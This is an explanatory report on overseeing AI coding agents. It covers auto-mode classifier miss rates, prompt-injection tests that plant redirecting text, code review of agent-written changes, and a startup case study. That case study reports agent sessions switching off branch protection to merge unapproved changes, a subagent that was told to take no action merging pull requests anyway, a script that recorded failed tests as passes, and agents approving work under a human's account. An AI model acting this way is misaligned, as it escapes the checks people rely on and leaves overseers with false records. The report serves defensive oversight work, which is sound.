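| Synthetic attempts to send out private data, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% missed |
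| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's improvements, August 2026 | Not reported | 7% missed |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees' agents, March 2026 | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |

The 17% comes from the most realistic dangerous cases but also the smallest sample, with only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not consented to the agent overwriting the branch's history.

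The Apollo figure partly reflects tuning. Apollo, a British AI safety company, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it with those attacks and others that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

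The classifier is usable because it rarely raises false alarms. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would correctly block eight or nine of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. Most blocks would be mistaken, but they would be few enough for a developer to examine. The small judge that Hegelich and colleagues tested would have blocked more than 9,800 of the harmless actions.

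OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with text planted in each scenario to redirect the agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

These results don't show whether Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's, because the Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them in bypass mode, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%, preventing about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

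Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

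The safety systems may flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates, so these percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. For example, each mode could have 63 serious incidents in 10,000 sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Developers also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but adds much less support than the experiment. A stronger study would randomly assign developers to a mode and count harm in every session.

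### The rollout since August

On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Companies on the Enterprise plan, or using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had to choose it.

That changed within about six weeks. In *Claude Code Modes Compared*, Aleinikov (2026) wrote on September 28 that auto mode had been the default since version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on November 12, confirms that the default now applies to interactive sessions on every plan. Manual mode is still the default for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data and for automated runs that specify no mode. Administrators can use managed settings to change the default or forbid auto mode.

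A company that had not set a default could therefore have moved from human to automated approval when its developers updated the client, although Anthropic said it would notify Enterprise administrators first. An internal policy that "a developer approves every command" may no longer be accurate, so the company should check its settings before showing that policy to an auditor.

### Whether a vendor's classifier counts as the company's oversight

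A judge should be independent, informed and able to stop the action. Auto mode can stop most actions it reviews, and the client blocks an action if Anthropic's server doesn't return a verdict. Auto mode has limited information, as described above, and its independence is harder to assess.

The classifier is separate from the agent and doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, which protects it from persuasion. But Anthropic trains both models, so they may share blind spots. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code can use the agent's own model as the classifier. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid blocking too much. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests.

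Anthropic also decides how the reviewer works, and it changes the rules often. According to its changelog, it tightened auto mode on September 1 so that attempts to fetch a cloud machine's credentials are no longer automatically approved. On November 9 it loosened the rules for "mods", pieces of code that Claude can write and that run inside Claude Code. In auto mode, Claude Code now turns these on without asking, even where an administrator has set certain sandbox restrictions. A customer that tested auto mode in October would not have tested it under the current rules.

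The strongest argument for accepting the classifier anyway is that companies rely on outside products for many controls. Few people would say that a company has no malware protection because it bought its scanner and didn't write the detection rules. Auto mode also probably catches many more dangerous commands than the developer it replaces. A human approver would be more independent, but requiring one could let through more destructive commands, such as those that delete databases.

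A malware scanner only needs to recognize malware, but a classifier that reviews an agent's actions also has to apply the company's rules, because a push to an outside repository may be routine at one company and a leak at another. Administrators can specify which repositories, storage and domains the classifier should trust, and add prohibitions that no developer's request can override. The classifier becomes part of a company's own oversight if the company sets these rules, tests the classifier with planted commands from its own work, and assigns someone to read the blocked actions. The default settings are a useful safety feature, but a company that simply accepts them hasn't decided what the agent may do.

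Anthropic said in March that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The tester experiment is consistent with this advice because it measured typical approval under routine conditions. An administrator can follow the advice by adding ask rules, which still produce a prompt in auto mode, for a few commands such as pushing code.

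### Why people question plans more than commands

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, probably in part because the two involve different kinds of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. A plan to change how invoice totals are rounded concerns something the developer understands and cares about, but a long shell command concerns details the developer has delegated to the agent, often to avoid thinking about them.

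Developers also review a plan before the work starts, when they are deciding what they want, whereas the agent asks them to approve commands partway through, often while they are doing something else. Rejecting a plan is a normal part of revising it, and one of the standard answers is "No, keep planning", but refusing a command looks more like obstructing the work.

The two rates don't show that people are better at catching danger in plans. Many plans may propose the wrong feature, and a developer who rejects one for that reason might still overlook a step that deletes data. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as it did with commands.

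Even careful review of a plan doesn't limit what the agent does afterward. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally starts the work in auto mode, and the agent can take steps that the plan didn't mention. A developer who approves "fix the rounding function" doesn't get to review individual commands unless a rule or the classifier stops one, and may not have another chance to catch a mistake until the pull request.

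## Code review of agent-written changes

Once the agent opens a pull request, a colleague can read the finished change before it is merged. Studies of human teams show that reviewers improve code in many ways but often miss serious defects, especially security flaws. Agents can produce many more changes for people to read, and researchers disagree about whether people now review them more or less carefully.

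### What a reviewer sees and does

The reviewer of the invoice fix opens a page with a description of the change, a list of edited files, automated test results and a diff, which marks the lines the agent removed and added. The reviewer can comment on a line, request changes or approve. Branch protection can require an approval and a passing test run before the merge.

The diff shows little of the surrounding code. If another part of the program also rounds invoice totals, three correct lines here could still produce wrong totals there, and the reviewer has to know about that part to check for this. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers review code and then interviewed them. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Reviewers ran the changed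 code, emailed the author or, 20% to 40% of the time, went to talk to the author in person.

Discussing a change with its author is less useful to a reviewer when the author is an agent. The developer who requested the fix can explain why the company needs it, but may not know why the agent chose this approach. The agent can offer an explanation, but the reviewer can't be sure that it describes how the agent arrived at the change.

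### What reviewers caught before coding agents

Bacchelli and Bird also compared programmers' reasons for reviewing code with the comments that reviews produced. Of 873 programmers surveyed, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason. But of the 570 review comments they classified, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Most of the defect comments pointed out small errors in logic, and five of the 570 comments concerned security.

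The 14% figure is a share of comments, and it can't be converted to a catch rate because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. Authors who expect a review may also fix mistakes before asking for one. Still, the interviews are consistent with the figure. One senior developer had seen many reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three open-source projects and counted the defects developers fixed in each component during the six months after release. Their model adjusted for other likely causes of defects, such as a component's size, past defects and amount of recent change. Components with little discussion in review had up to five more defects than otherwise similar ones, and components where many changes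 skipped review had up to two more.

The share of changes reviewed helped explain defects in only two of the four releases, so sending every change through review did not guarantee good results. This supports treating coverage and catch rate separately. The study can't prove that discussion prevented defects, because well-run components may have both more discussion and fewer bugs. The follow-up *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to quality.

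A 2013 experiment measured the catch rate of 30 hired developers who reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some of their apparent skill was a greater willingness to flag code as vulnerable.

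Reviewers find some security flaws during ordinary code review. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. That count doesn't show how many vulnerable changes reviewers missed.

Reviewers miss security flaws partly because they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. In other experiments, many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it once researchers told them one was present. Specific instructions may therefore help, although many participants in one of these experiments still missed a flaw when nothing in the code made the attack visible.

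Attention also depends on the change itself and on how well the reviewer knows the files. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that a change's size, spread across files and presentation affect the reviewer's workload and the defects they find. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly because they notice subtler problems.

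A company can therefore expect a knowledgeable colleague to catch some logic errors in a small change and to make the code easier to maintain. It has much less reason to expect a random colleague to find a hidden vulnerability in a large one.

### How often people review agents' changes

Agarwal and colleagues collected the full pull request histories of 2,860 public GitHub repositories that had both agent-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, teams merged over 50% of agent changes without any human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human changes.

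The improvement is real, but "human review" here includes a review by the developer who invoked the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted merged changes by who took part in the review:

| People in the review | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
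| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 34.5% is much higher than 12% partly because it covers the whole period, including the months when most agent changes went unreviewed. It also gives every project equal weight, so it describes a typical project rather than a typical change. Suppose a large project leaves 90 of its 900 changes unreviewed and a small one leaves 90 of its 100. The average of the two projects' rates is 50%, but only 18% of all the changes went unreviewed.

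Whether agent-written changes appear to get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is considered a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and someone else took part in 25.4% of agent changes, compared with 48.0% of human changes. If the agent is considered the author, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agent changes rises to 65.5%.

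Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible and say the data can't settle which is right. For oversight, the stricter definition seems better. A developer reads an agent's code with fairly fresh eyes and may well notice an arithmetic error. But the same developer chose the task, wrote the request and wants the work finished, so they are likely to miss a misunderstanding in the request. A dishonest developer could also approve harmful code they had asked for, so it matters whose account gives the approval.

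Teams also seem to choose which agent changes to read. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed may save time, but poor tests won't catch mistakes in later changes that nobody reads.

### Why other studies give different figures

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) used AIDev, a large dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, to compare agent and human changes in the same repositories. Of the agent changes that received a review, 57.6% had only AI reviewers.

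The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 52.9%, so most of the agent figure reflects the general spread of AI review tools. Agent changes were also more likely to be reviewed at all. When unreviewed changes are included, people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each group, 30.1% of agent changes and 30.8% of human ones.

The content of human comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agent changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human changes. People may have read the change carefully before giving such an instruction, so this doesn't prove that they were less attentive. But Duma and colleagues count comments as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as ordinary human review, so the number of human reviewers overstates how much evaluation took place.

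Duma and colleagues' figures also differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues because the samples were different. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes, included small projects with as few as ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and followed them into 2026. Duma and colleagues included unmerged changes and required at least 100 stars.

In September, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, compared approvals by someone other than the author. They examined 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests from the first half of 2025 in five repositories:

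| | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a third party | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Agents had more difficulty getting approval, but people more often merged changes without it. By these figures, about 81% of merged agent changes had a third party's approval, compared with about 64% of merged human changes. By this measure, the control constrained agents more than it constrained people.

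This seems to contradict the finding that agent changes get less independent review, but the working arrangements differed. Almost all the agent changes in the five repositories came from Devin, which opens pull requests under its own bot account, and someone else usually has to merge them. Human authors could often merge their own work. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the developer who runs the agent can typically merge its changes. A company that gives its agent a separate account and no permission to merge may therefore see results closer to those in the five repositories.

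Strictness toward bots doesn't always improve the software. In one of the five repositories, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt. An AI reviewed the change two minutes later, but no one approved it, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got an approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

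That repository also shows how hard it is to count human reviews. On 220 of its 283 agent pull requests, a maintainer's account posted a comment stating that AI agents had written the review. A researcher who identified reviewers by their accounts would record a human reviewer on all 220.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent changes, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a revision. This was true of 165 of 167 Codex changes but only 11 of 49 Copilot changes. Some of this gap probably arises because developers can ask Codex for revisions before opening the pull request, and those revisions don't appear in the review.

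### Whether reviewers grow less careful

The testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in code review. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months of 2025.

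Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and comments on individual lines became about 22% less frequent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The changes weren't getting smaller. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think agent changes probably waited longer in a queue and then got less attention, though the delay could also mean that reviewers read more carefully. They conclude that habituation fits the evidence better than a justified increase in trust, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

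That last argument is weaker than it looks. If agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would find fewer problems, so they would approve more and comment less without being any less careful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time. Even in the later period, most reviews did not end in approval.

Agarwal and colleagues describe Yu and colleagues' result as contrary to their own, but both could be right. Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage, meaning how many changes got any human review, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did, which bears on the catch rate. Suppose a company raises its coverage from 50% to 88% while its reviewers' catch rate falls from 40% to 25%. Review would then stop 22% of harmful changes instead of 20%, because the lower catch rate would offset most of the gain from higher coverage.

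Qi and colleagues came closer to measuring what gets past review. They reran 30 merged changes in which an agent had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered a clear improvement, three fell short of the claimed gain, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in ways that weren't in the description. In one, a rate limiter meant to block users who send too many requests let a blocked user back in once more than 1,024 users were active.

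Qi and colleagues didn't choose these 30 changes at random. They picked ones that were practical to rerun and included a change to the tests, and they didn't rerun human changes for comparison. The results therefore can't show whether reviewers do worse with agents, only that people merged changes whose main claim was false without anyone having checked that claim adequately.

### How much reading time remains

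The time available for each change is a matter of simple division:

minutes per change = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing per day ÷ changes per day

Suppose the payments company has five reviewers who each spend 90 minutes a day on review, for a total of 450 minutes. Before adopting agents, the team produced 15 changes a day.

| Changes per day | Minutes per change | Minutes per reviewer if two people must read each change |
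|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 19 | 24 | 12 |
| 45 | 10 | 5 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 150 | 3 | 1.5 |

The second row roughly matches the 25% increase in pull requests that Anthropic reports for business users of auto mode. The team could probably handle that increase. At 60 changes a day, each change gets 7.5 minutes, a quarter of the original time. The multi-file performance fixes in Qi and colleagues' sample had a median of 148 changed lines of production code. Reviewing a fix of that size in 7.5 minutes would mean reading about 20 lines a minute, with no time left to look at the surrounding code.

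GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* suggests a ten-minute routine. The reviewer classifies the change, checks that it doesn't weaken the automated tests, looks for duplicated code, traces the most important path from input to output, checks security boundaries and asks for evidence that the change works. This is a sensible use of ten minutes, but the reviewer traces only one path through the code, so faults elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

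If the five reviewers follow this routine for every change, they can handle 45 a day. The other 15 join a queue that grows to 300 changes after 20 working days. The team will then feel pressure to read faster or skip some reviews. Each reviewer would have to spend six hours a day on review to give every change the original 30 minutes.

Developers who write less code by hand have more time to read. If each reviewer doubled their daily review time to three hours, 60 changes would get 15 minutes each. But agents' changes may need more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Reading for hours is also tiring, so reviewers may give the last change of the day less attention than the first, even if they spend the same time on both.

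### Whether people should review every change

Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyze 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, mostly to understand why practitioners disagree about review. Some want a person to read every change. Others would leave line-by-line checking to AI reviewers and automated tests, and have people decide whether the change is what the company wants. The posts show what practitioners believe and why, but not who is right, and some come from companies that sell review tools.

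One reason for people to read every change is that they know things no tool does. A colleague may remember that a similar change caused an outage last year, or that one large customer depends on an odd rounding rule. Reading also maintains that knowledge. If nobody reads the agent's code closely, nobody will understand it well enough to repair it in an emergency, and junior developers will lose a way of learning how the system works. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which hurried reviews leave people less able to do careful ones later.

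Supporters of automated review respond that people no longer have time to read changes carefully. A company that requires a person to approve 60 changes a day will get 60 approvals, but many may not reflect a real review. An AI reviewer can read every line within minutes and doesn't get tired. One article in the collection reports that CodeRabbit, an AI review product, caught about 82% of planted bugs, with a 15% false-positive rate. Agarwal and colleagues quote these figures as an example of the argument but did not test them. Other practitioners complain that such tools find style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy use.

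Reviewers who judge a change's intent without reading the code can miss errors in what the code does. One of the merged changes that Qi and colleagues reran was supposed to speed up a check on users' permissions, which a reviewer asked only about intent would reasonably approve. But the new code also changed the outcome in some cases, so that a failed condition on one role could cancel access that the user should have had through another. Somebody had to read the logic or test that case to notice the error.

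Automated tests are useful only if they can fail. Qi and colleagues could run the agent's tests on the old code for 28 of the merged changes, and in 17 cases every test passed even without the change. An agent can also get a failing change through by deleting or skipping the test that fails. GitHub advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests without an explicit justification.

A company can enforce some of this advice automatically. When an agent claims to have fixed a bug, the build pipeline can run the new test on the old code and reject the change if the test passes. This check takes no reviewer time, but it doesn't work for changes such as refactoring, where there is no bug for a new test to detect.

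Many practitioners prefer something between the two positions. The 239 people whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not reject AI-written changes in principle, but were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence beyond a passing test run and had a named person who would maintain it after merging. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 118 of which had policies on AI contributions. Of these policies, 78% allowed such contributions and 74% required human involvement. Submitters may be able to meet that requirement just by reading the change themselves, so it doesn't guarantee an independent review.

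GitHub recommends running automated review first, as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for human review. GitHub sells an automated reviewer, so it has an interest in recommending automated review, but the order makes sense because people then spend less time on mistakes that software can find. Running automated review first doesn't solve the capacity problem if people still have to read all 60 changes.

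The payments company could have its reviewers read selectively. If it sends 45 routine changes a day through automated checks alone, they can again spend 30 minutes on each of the other 15. How well this works depends on how the company selects those 15. It should choose them by which files a change touches, using a rule that the server enforces, because an agent's description might make a risky change sound routine. Changes to payment calculations, login code, the build pipeline and the tests themselves would always go to a person who knows that code.

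Under this policy, the company accepts that some defects will get through in the 45 changes nobody reads. It can estimate how many by having reviewers read a random few of those changes in full each day, and by planting known defects to see whether the automated checks catch them. Without the daily sample, the company would learn about serious flaws in these changes mainly from its customers. If a serious flaw turns up in a supposedly routine type of change, reviewers should go back to reading changes of that type.

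## Separation of duties when agents use people's accounts

A code-hosting server enforces separation of duties by requiring that the account approving a pull request differ from the one that opened it. This check is useful as long as each account stands for one person. But one coding agent can write a change under an engineer's account and another can approve it under a colleague's, and the check will still pass.

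### What the second person is for

The rule guards against both error and fraud. A second person has a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches customers, and a dishonest engineer has to deceive or recruit a colleague. If one engineer in 200 were willing to plant a backdoor, and the company paired authors with approvers at random, both would be willing in about one pair in 40,000.

Dishonest people can choose their partners, though, and two who cooperate can satisfy the rule on every change. An engineer who has a colleague's password doesn't need an accomplice. Administrators can usually switch the rule off for emergency repairs, and while it is off they can act alone. In a team of two, each person is the other's only approver, so releases stop when either is on holiday unless the team makes an exception.

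### The xz backdoor

Several of these weaknesses contributed to the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. By 2022 the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was working on it as an unpaid hobby and had little time for it.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless patch in October 2021, then sent useful ones. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), other accounts, probably fakes, then complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. By the end of December 2022, Tan was merging changes directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

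On February 23, 2024, Tan added the backdoor to the repository, hidden in binary files that looked like test samples. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0, whose download package contained a modified script that extracted the hidden code when certain Linux distributions built the software. On affected systems, an attacker with the right private key could run commands without logging in.

A developer, Freund, discovered the backdoor because remote logins had become slow. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Freund warned about the backdoor on March 29, before most distributions had adopted the affected versions.

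In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) suggest requiring a second authorized person to approve each merge. This would have stopped Tan from adding the test files alone, but it might not have stopped the attack. The approver would probably have been Collin, who trusted Tan, and nobody can review a binary sample by reading it. The rule would also not have covered the script that triggered the backdoor. Collin, who writes as Larhzu, notes that this code was never in the repository and that Tan created and signed the release packages.

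The attack also shows why separate accounts can't be assumed to belong to separate people. An account named Hans Jansen supplied the patches that later gave the backdoor a way into other programs. Collin reworked them and Tan merged the result. In 2024, Jansen returned to press Debian, a Linux distribution, to adopt the new version. The name appears to have no other presence online. If one group ran both accounts, a server that required only a different account's approval would have accepted Tan's approval of Jansen's work.

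Lins and colleagues also warn that attackers can steal a verified identity, or bribe or extort its owner into lending it. Tan instead spent 14 months doing useful work to gain the right to merge code alone, but a company can give a coding agent that right in a minute by starting it under an administrator's account.

### A startup whose agents shared its lead's account

Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, worked this way in 2026. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository between July 21 and October 16. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi, whose engineering team also had two software engineers. Agents contributed to at least 229 of the pull requests, which carried explicit markers of agent involvement, and probably to another 428 from Manji's account.

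Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session tracked the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. Most of this went through Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection settings. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had an account of its own.

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. It adopted a rule that a change could enter main (the shared branch) or production only through a pull request that someone other than the author had approved and that had passed a required test run.

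GitHub records which account made each approval and merge, but not whether a person or an agent was using it. To find out, Manji searched saved session transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. Of 30 matches checked by hand, 29 were correct. The transcripts went back only to September 14 because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, but they covered the whole period the team worked under the rule.

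### The gate test

Manji then checked every merge against the rule using GitHub's records of approvals and test runs, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. For each pull request, the test works as follows:

1. Take the last revision on the pull request's branch before the merge.
2. Find the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Use only each reviewer's latest verdict, and ignore dismissed approvals.
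3. Require at least one of these approvals to name exactly that revision.
4. Find the runs of the required check that started on that revision before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the test.
5. Take the run that started last, and require it to have succeeded and finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if it meets the requirements in steps 3 and 5. Step 3 matters because people and scripts often add code after a reviewer has approved. Between September 28 and October 16, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the branch had changed. Step 5 excludes tests that passed too late to justify a merge. The calculation took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run it every week.

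| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the gate test |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from October 3, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

These figures exclude 63 merges of library updates that a bot proposed. The later failures are more informative than those during setup, most of which broke no rule because administrators could still merge without approval.

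### Where the gate failed

During setup and transition, agents repeatedly switched off the protection. On September 25 one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its subagents' help, and restored the rule after just over two hours. On September 29 a script set required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. From September 30, during an emergency security repair, scripts lifted the rule before each merge and restored it immediately afterward.

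Of the 18 merges that failed the test in the transition period, 14 received an approval afterward and 4 never did. Manji describes the changes to the protection settings as deliberate exceptions, so the agents were not escaping their instructions. But agent sessions made every such change in the transcripts, using the same account they used to approve and merge. (The transcripts would not show a change that somebody made on GitHub's website.) If an agent can suspend a rule for ten seconds, the rule constrains it only while nobody, including the agent, wants an exception.

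A script also recorded failed tests as passes. On October 1, with enforcement off, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard on four pull requests. It read a summary of each pull request's status instead of the result of the required check, and merged all four as passing. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth was merged before any run of the check had started. The company's change log listed all four as passing. Bashi corrected the script to read the required check directly.

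The remaining failures happened outside the protected branches. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. Only the bottom one targeted main. On October 14 an engineer approved all eight, and an agent then merged the upper seven into the branches below them with a single command that took 58 seconds. The top pull request was ready to merge, but each merge changed the revision of the next pull request down, so that pull request's approval and test results no longer applied. The times below, in UTC, are for three of the eight.

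| | Top of the stack | Next one down | Combined change into main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 17:16:47 | 17:16:56 | 18:06:44 |
| First check on the merged revision started | 16:21:21 | 17:27:29 | 18:06:05 |
| An approval names the merged revision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gate test | Passed | Failed | Passed |

Six of the seven upper merges failed the test. None of the six broke Bashi's rule, which covered only main and production, and all of them later passed their checks. The gate at the bottom of the stack worked as intended. GitHub dismissed the old approval, and the combined change of 1,325 lines entered main only after the engineer approved it again and it passed the tests. Reviewing only the combined change is a reasonable design, but the engineer then has to read the whole change and can't rely on having approved its parts.

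Written instructions were the weakest of Bashi's controls. On August 19, a session started a subagent for research and told it to take no action, but the subagent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Bashi found out from a routine query, not from the subagent's report. Between September 21 and October 8, the company wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced 3 and partly enforced 7. The other 35 existed only as text, which an agent would see only if somebody gave it the file.

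### What the 71 approvals prove

All 263 merges into main from October 3 passed the gate test. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. The other 71 (27%) had approval only from the lead's account, and an agent session had submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers from an engineer's agent. Agents had helped write these 57 changes and had submitted the approvals, but GitHub recorded the work of two people.

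Sometimes Manji had decided to approve a change and a session passed the decision on. At other times, Manji left the decision to a session, with instructions to review the change critically. Manji did not record which approvals were which, so anywhere from 0 to 71 of these changes could have entered the product without a human decision.

Agents may also have helped review the other 192. One engineer told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so could not check how often an agent had submitted an approval from them.

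The 71 approvals show that a company can meet its separation rule on every merge and still not know whether a second person took part. The control's coverage of main was 100%, but its catch rate was unknown. The merge records also omit reviewers' conditions. On October 16, an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fix.

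The study covers one company with three engineers, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The results are unflattering to Manji's company, which makes exaggeration less likely, but Manji could have missed other incidents. The 27% rate shouldn't be applied to other companies, but the underlying problem is more general, because any server that identifies people by their accounts will accept an agent that uses one.

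### Keeping the second party human

Even when an agent has its own account, its approvals can still count toward a required review. Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. An agent could therefore approve a person's change, or another agent's, and satisfy a rule that only requires approval from an account other than the author's.

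The approval rule has to exclude agents. GitHub lets a repository list code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files, and require approval from one of them. If the list contains only people, agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't meet the requirement. The list should also have a code owner, so that an agent can't add its own account without a person's approval. A newer option is to require approval from a named team. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends doing this with a team made up only of people.

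Both arrangements depend on people keeping their credentials away from agents. Charlie Labs warns that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account or token from that person. A code-owner list would not have changed the 71 approvals at Bashi if Manji had been on it and the sessions had kept using Manji's account. The person's approval has to come through something the agent can't operate, such as a login that requires a physical security key and leaves no reusable token on the agent's machine.

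Agents must also be unable to change or bypass the protection settings, and even an exemption that looks harmless can allow a bypass. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) explains that administrators can exempt Copilot's agent from selected sets of rules because it can't meet all of them. For instance, it can't sign its changes cryptographically, so without an exemption GitHub disables it in repositories that require signatures. An administrator who grants the exemption should keep the signature rule in a separate set from the approval rule, or the agent may be exempt from both.

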